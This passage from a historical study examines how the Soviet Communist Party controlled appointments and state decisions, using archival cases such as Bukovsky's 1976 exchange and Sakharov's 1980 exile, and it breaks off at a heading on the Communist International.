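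In November 1987 a party congress endorsed Zhao Ziyang's plan to abolish the core groups gradually and create a professional civil service. Burns expected the party to stay dominant anyway, since it would still "recommend" candidates for the highest state posts. The party dropped the plan to abolish the core groups after Zhao fell from power in 1989. Its current regulations on selecting leading officials, revised in 2019, keep the principle that the party manages cadres, its term for officials. They require the party committee to decide before the state body acts, and they include a separate procedure for recommending candidates to people's congresses. Since 2018 the Organization Department has also run the civil service. The party does not publish the central list, so the list's current length is uncertain.

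### How far the control held

By mid-1946, the system behind the Soviet lists had partly stopped working, however formidable the lists look on paper, according to minutes Lewin found in the archives. The minutes are from a closed meeting on 21 June 1946, held by Aleksei Kuznetsov, a new Central Committee secretary, with staff of the department that ran the lists, then known as the Cadres' Directorate.

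Nobody had formally approved the list then in use. It included 5,697 officials, 14 per cent of the total, who were working without confirmation, some for about a year. The staff admitted that they did not know the people they were supposed to vet.

The war explains some of this. *The Nomenclature Policy of the Central Committee of the All-Union Communist Party* (Pivovarov and Boldovskiy, 2018) found that the central list grew fastest between 1939 and 1941, when it came to include almost every significant post in the country. It then shrank sharply as the Germans occupied Soviet territory and the party's control over state bodies weakened. The Directorate placed 96,000 officials during the war, always in a hurry.

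But the trouble continued after the leadership approved a new list in the autumn of 1946. Kuznetsov reported at the end of 1947 that a number of ministries were making 70 to 90 per cent of their decisions on centrally listed posts without first asking the Central Committee. They asked for approval much later, when the person had already started work or left the post. Inspectors found that in 48 of 57 ministries and agencies, the deputy minister in charge of personnel did not interview candidates. Ministers preferred to settle appointments with the Council of Ministers, where they took most of their other business and where, Kuznetsov joked, personnel came up somewhere near "metal, cement and timber".

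How much control the party had lost depends on how the Directorate handled late requests. If it often removed people whom a ministry had already installed, ministers would have chosen with the party in mind even when they did not ask first. Lewin gives no count of such reversals, but his account of the staff's behaviour suggests that they were rare. Most heads of the Directorate were afraid of offending ministers and usually sided with them, even against the Directorate's own specialists.

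During the war, ministries and their enterprises had also begun giving party secretaries bonuses and valuable gifts. They built the secretaries country houses and found their families places in good sanatoriums, at the state's expense. Some party bosses demanded food and goods from enterprises while much of the country was close to famine. Kuznetsov called the payments a form of bribery that made party officials dependent on the agencies they were supposed to supervise. He said party organisations "must regain their independence". The central apparatus had known about the payments but had not reported them. Stalin heard about them from Lev Mekhlis, the minister of state control, and in 1947 the Politburo issued a decree against the practice.

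Kuznetsov had just taken over personnel work from a rival, Malenkov, so he had good reason to describe it as a shambles. But the inspectors' counts support his account, and so do his staff, one of whom said "We lost power!", even though they were describing their own failure.

His remedy was for the central apparatus to stop managing the economy, including coal and steel output, and concentrate on personnel. Ministries would then have less reason and fewer chances to seek its favor. The reform lasted about two years. By early 1949 the Central Committee again had a department for each main branch of the economy. Stalin had Kuznetsov executed in 1950, in a purge of officials from Leningrad.

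The plan had a flaw that better execution would probably not have fixed. To judge whether someone would make a good minister of metallurgy, the party's staff had to know something about metallurgy and about how the ministry was doing. They could learn this only by dealing with the ministry constantly, and staff who did that tended to adopt its point of view. If they kept their distance, they were again approving names they did not recognise.

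### Did the ministries capture the party?

Lewin thinks the ministries eventually prevailed over the party. In his account, the party was a small bureaucracy trying to direct a much larger one, and it gradually became an appendage of the bureaucracy it was meant to control. He argues that officials already shared power under Stalin and held it fully after his death.

Stephen Whitefield reaches a similar conclusion about industry. According to the publisher's summary of his *Industrial Power and the Soviet State* (1993), Soviet leaders repeatedly tried to control the industrial institutions they had created, and failed each time. Gorbachev's reforms were the last attempt. Whitefield adds that the attempts destabilised the country and eventually helped to bring down the state.

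Hough and colleagues describe how capture could happen without bribery. As the party's staff became more expert, the officials who handled personnel for a branch of the economy increasingly came from that branch, and they looked for the same qualities in a candidate as the ministry did. The party still approved every appointment, but for the great majority of listed posts, the criteria would have been "little different if party nomenklatura did not exist".

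Similarly, at the top, the general secretary could dismiss ministers and provincial secretaries, but these officials filled the Central Committee, which could dismiss him, as it had dismissed Khrushchev. Brezhnev was careful not to offend them. At each congress under him, fewer than one in ten of the committee members still alive lost their seats. Voslensky likewise thought that anyone on the lists could expect to stay on them. Officials have little to fear from a power of dismissal that their superiors hardly ever use. This seems more important than the bonuses, which the Politburo could at least forbid.

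Jerry Hough had been more impressed by the party fifteen years earlier, in *The Soviet Prefects* (1969), a detailed study of how local party bodies dealt with industry over two decades. According to David Cattell's review of the book, Hough found that the first secretary of a province was still the local boss, who settled disputes between agencies and got scarce supplies moving, and that he kept this position through his control of key appointments. The party had also raised the education of its own staff so that specialists would not intimidate them. In the later paper, Hough and colleagues observe that the staff who could argue with engineers were mostly engineers themselves, but they still maintain that the party leadership never lost the power to make final decisions.

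Khrushchev gave the clearest demonstration of that power in 1957. Kibita's *Moscow–Kiev relations sovnarkhoz reform* describes Khrushchev's plan to abolish the industrial ministries and give their authority to regional economic councils and the governments of the republics. The Supreme Soviet passed the plan at his request. Taiwan Review's *Decentralization Of Soviet Industry* (1957) reported that ninety-two councils would replace nineteen ministries. According to Commentary's *Khrushchev's Russia*, his victory over the Politburo majority that summer restored the primacy of the head of the party machine. If the ministries had held supreme power, they should have been able to prevent their own abolition.

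But Khrushchev's successors restored the industrial ministries in 1965, within a year of removing him. A party leader could break up the ministries, but he could not run a centrally planned economy for long without something like them. The officials whose careers Khrushchev had upset also had seats in the body that voted him out.

The party could also take back smaller powers. Harasymiw notes that after letting state bodies fill certain posts themselves, it could return those posts to its own lists whenever it saw fit. Hahn (2015), in *Perestroika's Demise*, argues that the end of the party's control made a great difference, because the apparatus's control of personnel and resources had held the ministries, the security forces and the territories together. If so, the ministries had not already been running the country by themselves. Lewin points out that the ministries outlived the party.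 Both can be right, since a ministry may survive the loss of whatever made it work with other organisations.

Much of the disagreement comes from asking who held power in general. For an ordinary listed post, the ministry usually had effective authority, because the party's staff did not know the candidate or did not want a quarrel. The leadership could still win when it cared enough to fight, as it did in 1957. But it could fight over only a few matters at a time, and the central list alone had more than 41,000 posts. It fought less often under Brezhnev. The capture case is therefore strongest for everyday administration and the later decades, and weakest when a leader was willing to risk his own position.

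Lewin warns that the nomenklatura was "no key to the system" and explains only part of how it worked. Many people got their jobs through relatives, friends or bargains between agencies, and the system could work only by breaking many of its own rules. The secret police, as well as the personnel department, could end a career. In 1946 Kuznetsov was most annoyed that when unsuitable officials did lose their posts, Viktor Abakumov, the head of the secret police, had initiated their removal.

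## How a party decision became an act of the state

By controlling appointments, the party filled state offices with people who would probably cooperate. These officials still needed to know what the party wanted in a particular case, and they needed a legal document to act on. The party's central offices met both needs through a routine exchange of documents, which usually ended with a state body issuing the party's decision in its own name.

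Before the archives opened in the 1990s, historians reconstructed this routine from official announcements and émigrés' accounts. They can now trace individual decisions from one office to the next. Many of the available papers come from Vladimir Bukovsky, a former political prisoner who copied thousands of party documents in Moscow in 1992, including some about his own expulsion from the Soviet Union.

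### The route of a decision

A decision usually began as a memorandum to the Central Committee from a ministry, the KGB (the security police) or another agency. The committee had hundreds of members and met only a few times a year, so in practice the memorandum went to its apparatus. The department responsible for the subject consulted other agencies and drafted a decision, along with any documents that had to follow from it, such as telegrams, press reports or state decrees. The Secretariat or the Politburo approved the package, the apparatus sent extracts from the minutes to the state bodies, and they acted on them.

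A party decision could be one sentence long, because the memorandum proposing it already contained the details. On 20 January 1977, Yuri Andropov, the chairman of the KGB, and Roman Rudenko, the procurator-general (the country's chief prosecutor), proposed in a memorandum measures against Yuri Orlov, Alexander Ginzburg and other human rights campaigners. The resolution, in the National Security Archive's *On Measures for the Curtailment of the Criminal Activities of Orlov, Ginsburg* (1977), only approves the measures they proposed. The KGB arrested Orlov and Ginzburg the next month. By law, Rudenko did not need a party body's consent to prosecute anyone.

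The Politburo dealt with foreign policy, security and the largest economic questions. The Secretariat handled more routine business, some of it minor. On 1 March 1977 it approved the wording of a report by TASS, the state news agency, about President Jimmy Carter's meeting with Bukovsky, according to the Bukovsky Archive's *Bukovsky-Carter press release* (2018). The recipient of the top-secret extract recording this decision had fifteen days to return it to the party's General Department.

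Civil servants everywhere draft decrees for others to sign. The Soviet case was unusual because state agencies asked a party body for a state decree, and the body with the legal power to issue it came last in the process.

### Departments, party groups, shared members and joint decrees

In the 1930s, the party's departments had wide powers over the corresponding commissariats (ministries), as Rees describes in *Leaders and Their Institutions*. They could investigate a commissariat, demand its documents, question the commissar, report to higher party bodies, and give instructions on carrying out policy. The sections for industry, agriculture and transport often bypassed Sovnarkom and dealt directly with the commissariats under it. In 1933 the leadership also set up political departments inside the commissariats for agriculture, railways and water transport. These departments reported to the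 party's Secretariat.

A department that gave instructions this detailed was close to doing the commissariat's job. Soviet officials called it *podmena*, or substitution, when the party did a state body's work instead of directing that body. Party leaders repeatedly condemned it, starting with the congress of 1919, which resolved that the party should guide the soviets and not replace them. But the same leaders held party secretaries responsible for harvests and factory output. A secretary who might lose his job over a bad harvest had a strong reason to give orders to the farms himself.

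Party groups worked inside the elected bodies. The party's 1961 rules provided for a group in any such body with at least three party members, who had to follow the instructions of the party committee at the same level. About seven in ten Supreme Soviet deputies in Brezhnev's time belonged to the party, so a united group could pass anything. The group probably made little difference there, because the party had also approved the other deputies. Such groups had mattered more in 1917 and early 1918, when Bolsheviks sat in the soviets beside members of rival parties and could lose a vote.

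The two hierarchies also shared many leaders. In February 1932, six of the ten full members of the Politburo ran central state bodies. They were the premier, the chairman of the Central Executive Committee, the head of the planning agency, and the commissars for heavy industry, transport and defence. All three candidate members, who could not vote, also held state posts. This overlap saved time because the premier had helped to make the party's decisions and did not need them explained.

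The party also controlled commissars who had no seat in the Politburo, so its control did not come from these shared members. In the mid-1930s, Maxim Litvinov ran foreign affairs and Genrikh Yagoda ran the political police, and both took orders from Politburo members without being members themselves. Rees notes that foreign affairs and internal security were among the subjects the Politburo always handled itself.

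Shared membership makes it harder to say who was directing whom. On 7 January 1974 the Politburo discussed what to do about the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, whose *Gulag Archipelago* had just come out in Paris. The minutes, in the Bukovsky Archive's *Deportation or the Madhouse*, show that Nikolai Podgorny, who was head of state as chairman of the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, asked whether any country would take Solzhenitsyn without his consent. Podgorny suggested that they choose between a trial and deportation according to which was "most advantageous to us". Five weeks later the Presidium took away Solzhenitsyn's citizenship, and the KGB put him on a plane to West Germany.

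Podgorny clearly had a say in what he signed, but he had it as a member of the Politburo, in a discussion that most members of the Presidium did not hear.

Joint decrees connected the party and state hierarchies more openly. After 1930 Sovnarkom and the Central Committee began to issue decrees together. Molotov usually signed first, as premier, and Stalin second. By 1936 these decrees seem to have been discussed mainly in the Politburo. The constitution gave the party no power to make law, so the decrees needed the government's name to have legal force. Adding the party's name also made local party committees answerable for the results. The practice lasted into the Gorbachev years.

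The Politburo could issue a decision as a joint decree, a party resolution, an ordinary government decree, or an order from a single commissariat. Rees found that the Politburo had approved almost every decree of Sovnarkom and the Central Executive Committee in advance. So for the 1930s at least, the name at the head of a decree is very weak evidence of who made the decision.

### The exchange of Vladimir Bukovsky, December 1976

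In 1976 Bukovsky was serving a seven-year sentence, partly for giving foreign journalists material about healthy people whom the authorities had confined in psychiatric hospitals. Luis Corvalán, the general secretary of the Chilean Communist Party, had been in prison without trial since the military coup of 1973. In the autumn of 1976 a Danish committee proposed that the two governments release the men at the same time, and Chile agreed.

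The Bukovsky Archive's *Corvalan-Bukovsky* describes the six-page Politburo file on the exchange. On 14 December the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wrote to the Central Committee with Andropov and Boris Ponomarev, head of the party's International Department. They recommended accepting 18 December as the date and sending a special plane, a doctor and a representative of Ponomarev's department. They also wanted the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet to adopt a decree deporting Bukovsky before the handover, so that guards could fly him out in custody without his agreement. They had cleared this with Rudenko and attached a draft decree, but did not mention consulting the Presidium.

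The Politburo approved the exchange on 15 December. The three men sat on the body they had written to, Andropov and Gromyko as full members and Ponomarev as a candidate member. This was partly why such papers could be approved in a day.

On 14 December 1976, two KGB officers visited Bukovsky's mother and told her that the "Soviet government" had decided on the exchange and that her son would leave on the 18th, although the KGB's chairman was still asking the Politburo to approve that date. This account comes from *The Release of Bukovsky, December 1976* (1976), a report in A Chronicle of Current Events, the typewritten bulletin that Soviet human rights campaigners circulated underground. Bukovsky later counted at least three Politburo discussions of his case, so the leaders had probably agreed to the exchange in principle by then, and they may have settled the date by telephone.

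Bukovsky had just asked for permission to settle in England. On 13 December his mother received two applications from him, one addressed to Podgorny and the other to the visa office, and she forwarded them the same day. These were the proper authorities, but the memorandum of 14 December does not mention the applications, which may not have arrived yet. Bukovsky learned about the exchange only when he was on the plane.

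On 18 December his guards took Bukovsky in handcuffs to Zurich, although the papers had named Geneva. The Presidium published no decree. Bukovsky wrote that it had issued one, "it seems", and that he first saw it sixteen years later. He may have seen the draft in the Politburo's file, which would not prove that anyone at the Presidium signed it. The strongest evidence that the plan went through is that he travelled in custody and without being asked, as the decree was supposed to allow.

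Bukovsky also kept his citizenship, his conviction still stood, and his guards gave him a Soviet passport valid for five years. He explains that the authorities had no legal way to hold in custody a foreigner or a man whose conviction they had annulled, so they could keep him in handcuffs only if they left his citizenship and conviction in place. He found this hilarious, and wondered when they had become so careful about asking permission.

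The foreign minister and the head of the KGB wanted this decree in place before the plane left, even though nobody outside a small circle was going to see it. That would be odd if the Presidium existed only for display. A likely reason is that the guards and prosecutors wanted legal cover if anyone later asked why they had taken a prisoner abroad. Officials who broke the law on a leader's word had sometimes been punished when the leaders changed. A body with only nominal power can be useful to the people who carry out decisions, even when the public never sees its decrees.

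### The exile of Andrei Sakharov, January 1980

Andrei Sakharov helped create the Soviet hydrogen bomb before he became the country's best-known dissident. In January 1980 he told Western journalists that Soviet troops should leave Afghanistan, and that if they stayed, Moscow should not host that summer's Olympics. According to Sakharov.space's *In Exile*, the KGB proposed removing him from Moscow, and the Politburo agreed.

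The Bukovsky Archive's *8 January 1980* (Pb 177/X) Sakharov describes three pages of drafts that came with the decision of 8 January: an announcement for TASS, a decree taking away Sakharov's state awards, and a decree exiling him from Moscow. The exile decree was to go out in the name of the Presidium, with blank lines for its chairman and secretary to sign. It cited representations from the procurator-general and the KGB, and stated that Sakharov's actions met the criteria for treason and anti-Soviet agitation. It sent him to "a part of the country that is closed for visits by foreigners", without naming a town, barred him from contact with foreigners and "anti-social elements", and put the KGB and the interior ministry in charge of watching him.

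Two weeks later, on 22 January, police stopped Sakharov's car on his way to work and KGB officers took him to the procurator's office. Alexander Rekunkov, the first deputy procurator-general, read him a decree of the Presidium that dealt only with the awards. Rekunkov then added that "it has been decided" to banish him to the city of Gorky, about 400 kilometres east of Moscow, but did not say who had decided it.

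In his memoir, which Time excerpted as *Sakharov: Years in Exile*, Sakharov recalled that the paper had no date, did not mention banishment, and had Brezhnev's typed name but no signature. He asked why, and Rekunkov said something about "technicalities". Sakharov regretted not asking on whose authority he was being sent away. He hadn't asked because he thought it pointless to argue law with people who did not respect it.

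The press was just as vague about the exile. That evening the government newspaper *Izvestia* reported that the Presidium had taken away Sakharov's awards and the Council of Ministers had taken away his prizes. It did not report the exile until the next day, when an article attributed it to "the competent agencies". On 30 January the Supreme Soviet's gazette printed the awards decree with the date 8 January. Based on its number, the decree should have appeared two issues earlier, according to the Chronicle of Current Events in *Sakharov in exile, January-April 1980* (1980).

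On the same day, a deputy procurator in Gorky accused Sakharov of breaking a ban based on a decree of the Presidium. Sakharov said this was the first time anyone had connected the Presidium with anything except his awards. Later that year, he complained in his *Open Letter to the President of the Academy of Sciences* (1980) that none of the institutions responsible for the law had accepted responsibility for banishing him.

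An exile decree did exist, however. Sakharov.space shows that the Sakharov Archive has a copy, also dated 8 January. When party officials proposed bringing Sakharov back in 1986, they thought they had to draft another decree to cancel it. This evidence doesn't settle whether Brezhnev ever signed the exile decree by hand, but the state did produce the document the Politburo had ordered, and then kept it from Sakharov.

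Sakharov's treatment closely followed the Politburo's draft. Officials in Gorky added the details. They forbade him to leave the city or to write to or telephone anyone abroad, including his family, and ordered him to report regularly to the police. Someone had also chosen Gorky as the place of exile. These were ordinary steps in carrying out a decision, and there is no sign that the Presidium changed anything of substance in the draft before he was exiled.

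The dates also suggest that the Presidium did not deliberate. Both decrees carry the date of the Politburo's decision. The Presidium included a deputy chairman from each of the fifteen republics, so its members are very unlikely to have all met and debated the matter that day.

Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Sakharov Exiled* explains that the leaders wanted a decree from the highest organ of the state because it could make Sakharov's exile legal without a trial. To imprison him, they would have needed a trial and proof that he had broken a law. This motive is plausible, but the decree's legality was doubtful. The draft declared that Sakharov had done what the criminal code calls treason, and under the Soviet constitution only a court could find a person guilty of a crime. Sakharov kept demanding a trial for this reason. Publishing the decree would have made the legal problem public,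 which may be why the leaders published only the other, harmless decree.

### Who headed the party and who headed the Presidium

Sakharov's exile has one weakness as an example of party rule behind a state body. In 1980 Brezhnev was both general secretary and chairman of the Presidium, so a defender of the formal account could say that he exiled Sakharov as head of state and merely consulted his party colleagues first. Time's *The Silencing of Sakharov* attributed the awards decree to "President Leonid Brezhnev". The Bukovsky case does not have this problem, because Podgorny then headed the Presidium, and neither does the end of Sakharov's exile in 1986.

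| | Bukovsky's expulsion, 1976 | Sakharov's exile, 1980 | Sakharov's return, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the proposal | Foreign minister, KGB chairman, head of the International Department | KGB | A Politburo member, the KGB chairman, the president of the Academy of Sciences |
| Drafts for state decrees | Deportation in custody | Exile; loss of awards | End of exile; pardon for his wife |
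| General secretary | Brezhnev | Brezhnev | Gorbachev |
| Chairman of the Presidium | Podgorny | Brezhnev | Gromyko |
| What the public learned of the state's part | Nothing about a decree | The awards decree | The pardon and the permission to return |

The party followed the same procedure in 1986 to end Sakharov's exile in Gorky. On 9 December, Yegor Ligachev of the Politburo and two co-signatories advised the Central Committee that bringing Sakharov back would now have "fewer political costs" than keeping him there. The last four pages of their report were draft decrees, according to the Bukovsky Archive's *Release Sakharov & Bonner* (2017). A week later Gorbachev, who held no top state office, telephoned Sakharov to tell him he could come home. A deputy foreign minister then told reporters that the Supreme Soviet had pardoned Sakharov's wife, Elena Bonner, according to the Los Angeles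 Times article *Sakharov Exile Ends; He'll Return to Post in Moscow*. Gromyko, the head of state at the time, had asked the party ten years earlier for a Presidium decree against Bukovsky.

Even the 1976 case is imperfect evidence, because Podgorny sat in the Politburo and nothing suggests that he objected. The papers show where the request went and who settled it, but not what would have happened if the Presidium had refused, since it never did in any of these cases. Podgorny's career is better evidence on that question. The Central Committee dropped him from the Politburo in May 1977, and by mid-June Brezhnev had his state office.

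### The decline of the Politburo under Stalin

Soviet party bodies could become nominal too, as China's later did under Deng. In the 1920s the Politburo met every week, almost always on a Thursday. Getty (2009), in *Stalin as Prime Minister*, puts the average for 1930 at seven or eight meetings a month. Over the next decade the meetings nearly stopped, as Rees found from the official records:

| Year | Formal Politburo meetings |
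|---|---|
| 1932 | 47 |
| 1933 | 24 |
| 1934 | 18 |
| 1935 | 15 |
| 1936 | 9 |
| 1937 | 6, all before July |
| 1938 | 4 |
| 1939 | 2 |
| 1940 | 2 |

Getty's account of 1936 matches this table. He found nine meetings, with none in three months and one in each of the others.

The amount of business did not fall in the same way. *The Politbiuro in the 1930s*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, gives a yearly average of about 3,000 agenda items for the decade. At that rate, each of the nine meetings in 1936 would have had to handle more than 300. Instead, members gave their views between meetings, a practice called *opros*, or polling. They had the right to object but very rarely did. The results went out as Politburo resolutions, whether or not the Politburo had met. In April 1937, on Stalin's initiative, the Politburo also set up two five-man commissions to settle urgent business.

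The Secretariat, too, almost stopped holding formal sessions after 1933, but it continued to issue numbered minutes. Stalin had not attended its meetings since 1929.

Both historians think decisions moved to small groups around Stalin. Getty describes informal gatherings of top leaders, some of them outside the Politburo. Rees points to the appointments diary of Stalin's Kremlin office, which records more than 7,000 different visitors between 1924 and 1953. All Politburo members came regularly, often in the evening and into the early hours. Stalin also saw factory directors, weapons designers and regional police officers there, so he could check what his ministers told him. His colleagues had no comparable source of information.

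Fewer meetings do not prove that the members lost power. The old sessions were slow and crowded. One in March 1929 had 51 people present, only eight of them full members. The members were busy and saw each other almost every night, so they may not have needed another meeting. Prime ministers in parliamentary countries also settle many matters with a few colleagues before the full cabinet hears of them, a comparison that Getty's title suggests.

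But ministers in a cabinet can sometimes stop a prime minister, and Rees concludes that the Politburo never stopped Stalin. Older histories, relying on émigré accounts, describe a moderate faction that blocked him in 1932 when he wanted to execute Martemyan Ryutin, a party official who had written a long attack on him. Rees found no archival evidence of a split between moderates and hard-liners. By the test of who would win a disagreement, the Politburo's power was therefore nominal by the late 1930s, at least on anything Stalin cared about.

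The number of meetings is also a poor guide to when the change happened. Trotsky was already complaining between 1923 and 1925, when the Politburo met every week, that Stalin and his allies settled the important questions beforehand. Stalin still wanted the Politburo to remain strong against everyone else. In September 1931 he complained to his deputy Lazar Kaganovich that Sergo Ordzhonikidze, who ran heavy industry and disliked some decisions, was using the Politburo to overturn them. Stalin wrote that this would turn it into "an organ for rubber stamping" what the commissariats wanted.

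The decline was also reversible. Within a few years of Stalin's death, a party leader could again lose a vote in the Politburo, as Khrushchev did in 1957. The Politburo's formal position in the party had hardly changed since the 1930s, when a resolution could carry its name and a proper number without any meeting.

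## What was admitted in public and what was kept secret

In January 1980, any Soviet citizen could read in the constitution that the Communist Party determined the country's home and foreign policy. But when the Politburo exiled Andrei Sakharov that month, the press attributed the decision to "the competent agencies" rather than to the Politburo. Rulers can disclose some facts about party rule while concealing others. The Soviet party was open about the principle that it led, partly open about the bodies and procedures through which it led, and secretive about most of its particular decisions.

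### The leading role in public texts

The party called the principle its leading role. According to official theory, the party was the vanguard, or most advanced part, of the working class and was therefore entitled to guide the state and every other organisation. Party leaders published this claim early and made it more specific over the next sixty years.

In March 1919, the Eighth Party Congress passed the resolution on guiding the soviets instead of replacing them. In it, the delegates also called on the party to win "undivided political mastery" in the soviets and practical control over all their work. The party was to do this through the soviet bodies and within the Soviet constitution, although the constitution then in force did not mention the party. Within a year and a half of taking power in the name of these councils, the party had announced that it meant to control them. This was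 still only an aim, and the delegates left open how much of the soviets' business the party would decide.

Stalin, the party's general secretary, described the practice publicly in *Concerning Questions of Leninism* (January 1926). He wrote that the soviets and other mass organisations decided "not a single important political or organisational question" without guiding directions from the party, which comes close to a definition of effective authority. But he was arguing against Zinoviev, who equated the rule of the working class with the rule of the party. Stalin insisted that the two were different, because the party gave directions and the soviets carried them out, and he denied that the party had taken the soviets' place.

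The 1936 constitution put the doctrine into Soviet law, but not prominently. *The 1977 Soviet Constitution* (Kavass and Christian, 1979) points out that the party did not even get a sentence to itself. Article 126 listed it last among the organisations that citizens could join, and called it the "leading core" of all working people's organisations, "both social and state". The new admission was the word "state", which included government bodies among those the party led. Stalin was much plainer in his speech on the draft. He said it preserved the party's "present leading position" and that only one party could exist in the country. He argued that parties represented classes with opposed interests, and that the Soviet Union no longer had such classes.

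Czechoslovakia in 1960 and Romania in 1965 gave their ruling parties a prominent place in new constitutions, and the Soviet leaders eventually did the same. The constitution that the Supreme Soviet of the USSR (1977) adopted on 7 October moved the party up to Article 6, which described it as the "leading and guiding force" of society and the nucleus of all state organisations. Under the same article, the party determined "the course of the home and foreign policy of the USSR", a more definite power than any earlier Soviet constitution had given it. Under Article 2, the people still exercised state power through the soviets, to which all other state bodies answered. Article 6 did not mention the Politburo, the Secretariat or the control of appointments.

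Western newspapers took Article 6 as a proclamation of party dictatorship. Brezhnev replied that setting the party against the people was like setting the heart against the rest of the body. The final text added a sentence to the published draft, requiring party organisations to work within the framework of the constitution. According to Kavass and Christian, Brezhnev justified the addition by citing a statement that the Eighth Congress of Soviets had adopted at Lenin's urging. The statement almost certainly came from the Eighth Party Congress instead, whose 1919 resolution contained nearly the same phrase. The sentence did little to restrain the party, because no court could hear a complaint that the party had violated it.

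### Late codification or normalization?

The party proclaimed its supremacy in 1919, at the congress that established the Politburo, and Lenin publicly defended one-party dictatorship the same year. For the principle of party leadership, "late codification" therefore describes the series of texts from 1919 to 1977 better than "normalization", though the series resembles both. Normalization here means the process by which people come to admit an unofficial power arrangement in public, justify it and treat it as ordinary, not the return of hard-line rule in Czechoslovakia after the Soviet invasion of 1968. The party came closest to leaving its rule unacknowledged in the first months after October 1917, when the Bolsheviks governed under the slogan "All power to the soviets".

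Kavass and Christian likewise conclude that the party gained no power in 1977, only constitutional legitimacy for the power it already had. They quote an émigré human rights campaigner, Alexander Voronel, who thought the new constitution better than Stalin's because it was "at least more honest". The West German jurist Boris Meissner, whom they also cite, suggested that the party had gained the power to exercise governmental as well as social functions. That may be right as a reading of the law, but it is hard to name anything the party did after 1977 that it had not done before.

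Soviet leaders had long admitted that the party led, but its offices and inner bodies only gradually became a more ordinary part of public business. In August 1939 Stalin, who headed no state body, negotiated in person with the German foreign minister, but Molotov signed the pact. In 1972 Brezhnev was neither premier nor head of state, yet he signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Richard Nixon in his capacity as general secretary. He signed the Helsinki Final Act in the same capacity three years later. Foreign governments had come to treat a party official's signature as binding the Soviet state. At home, *Pravda* began in late 1982 to print short reports on the Politburo's weekly meetings.

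In the 1930s the Soviet leadership became more open about the party's leading role, which Stalin put into the constitution, but less open about its decisions. In *Secret Leviathan*, the economic historian Mark Harrison repeats a simple measure of this growing secrecy, the amount of material the government published on each five-year plan. The first plan, in 1929, filled four volumes, the second filled two, and the third, in 1938, filled one. After the war, the fourth plan took up six pages of *Pravda* and the fifth took up three.

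### The machinery and its secrets

Much of the party's organization was public. The Communist Party of the Soviet Union (1986) published its rules, even in English. They described how the congress, the Central Committee, the Politburo and the Secretariat were related, and included selecting personnel among the Secretariat's main tasks.

The party never published its appointment lists. Lewin thinks some Russian writers exaggerate when they call the nomenklatura the regime's ultimate secret. The party admitted that it filled the top state posts, and the department that did the work was well known. But outsiders didn't know details such as which body had to approve appointments to a given post, so they could not tell who a particular minister or newspaper editor owed his job to.

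The party also openly required party groups, made up of its members in other organisations, to follow its instructions, but it kept individual cases secret. On 17 March 1920 three members of the Politburo, including Lenin, discussed a breach of this rule by the party group in the trade unions' central council. The decision appears in *Resolutions of the Politbureau of the C.C., R.C.P.(B.)* (Lenin, 1963), which was first published forty-three years later.

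The leaders also hid decisions from their own party. Members of the Central Committee, which formally stood above the Politburo, had the right to receive the Politburo's minutes. In November 1919 the leadership, apparently at Stalin's insistence, ordered Nikolai Krestinsky, then a party secretary, to record the most important decisions in a separate special file. Graziosi (1999), in *The new Soviet archival sources*, observes that Central Committee members lost an important part of their right as a result. Some entries in the ordinary minutes later only referred the reader to the special file. Getty (2017), in *Files, Folders, and Special Folders*, calls these files the most secret documents of all. They also held thirty-one transcripts of Politburo discussions from 1923 to 1938, which, according to the Hoover Institution, scholars could not consult for almost seventy years.

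Written rules barred officials from citing such decisions in public. One set is printed in the margin of a Secretariat paper dated 10 April 1989, translated in the Bukovsky Archive's *Special Training* (2016). These rules prohibited photocopying the Secretariat's minutes, taking notes from them, retyping its resolutions, or referring to them in the press or other publicly accessible documents. A civil servant who drafted a state decree for publication therefore could not mention the Secretariat resolution that had called for it. The rules were still in print two weeks after the first contested Soviet elections in seventy years, when censors were letting newspapers discuss almost anything.

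Officials could cite party decisions freely within the state's secret channels. In 1961 the CIA obtained an order in which the Soviet defence ministry passed on a top secret Secretariat decree about training propaganda staff and added its own five-page covering document. *Ministry of Defense Order Transmitting a CC/CPSU Decree* (Helms 1961) contains the full translation that the agency's Richard Helms sent to the State Department. The officers who had to carry out the decree could see that it came from the party, but it was kept secret from everyone else.

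Even the secret record was sometimes vague. The Bukovsky Archive's *CPSU, Ideology & Politics* lists two documents from December 1979 that record the decision to invade Afghanistan, which appears in them as "A". In the first, the CPSU Central Committee's *Resolution of the CC CPSU*, the Politburo approves the "evaluations and measures" of Andropov, Gromyko and the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, and lets the three men make minor changes as they go along. The resolution names none of the measures, so someone who read only this document would not have learned that an invasion was about to begin.

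The state's own acts were nearly as secret as the party's, so all this should not be read as an effort to hide the party behind the state. Harrison cites a count by the historian R. W. Davies, which found that the central government and its main economic committee issued 32,415 decrees between 1930 and 1941 and published 3,990 of them, or about one in eight. Most of the rest were for official use only, and more than 5,000 were top secret. The Bukovsky Archive includes an unpublished 1972 decree on the warnings the KGB could give citizens, so citizens were subject to a law they could not read.

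The Bolsheviks developed the habit of secrecy during their years as an illegal party. They called it *konspiratsiia*, which Harrison translates as "conspirativeness", and after 1917 they made it a code for running a government. The Politburo issued rules on secret documents in 1922 and extended them repeatedly over the decade. In 1927 it resolved that officials should disclose secret matters only to those for whom knowing them was "absolutely necessary". Every secret paper had to pass between named people who were responsible for it, through channels open only to those the authorities had vetted. From 1922 each state office and enterprise had a secret department for this work, staffed by party members and supervised by the secret police.

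These rules were secret too. In a provincial archive in September 1990, the historian Sheila Fitzpatrick found an instruction from the early 1930s about party correspondence and "other conspiratorial documents". The archive's director had never come across the phrase. Harrison also searched a collection of 600,000 digitised Russian books for "Glavlit", the short name of the censorship office founded in 1922. In the 1920s the word appeared up to once in every four books' worth of text, but from 1931 until the late 1980s it almost vanished. Some of the earlier mentions were probably just the permit numbers that publishers printed in their books, but the word's near absence for over fifty years is still striking for an office that by one estimate had 70,000 employees.

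Officials even withheld figures from colleagues who needed them. In August 1948 the finance ministry asked the interior ministry to confirm how many prisoners and guards were in the labour camps, because it had to budget for their upkeep. The interior ministry refused because too many people in the finance ministry and the banks would see the numbers. Harrison's *Secrecy* reports that Gorbachev recalled decades later that only two or three people had access to the data on military industry. Most members of the Politburo, the country's highest decision-making body, could not find out what the country's largest programme cost.

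### Denials about the Communist International

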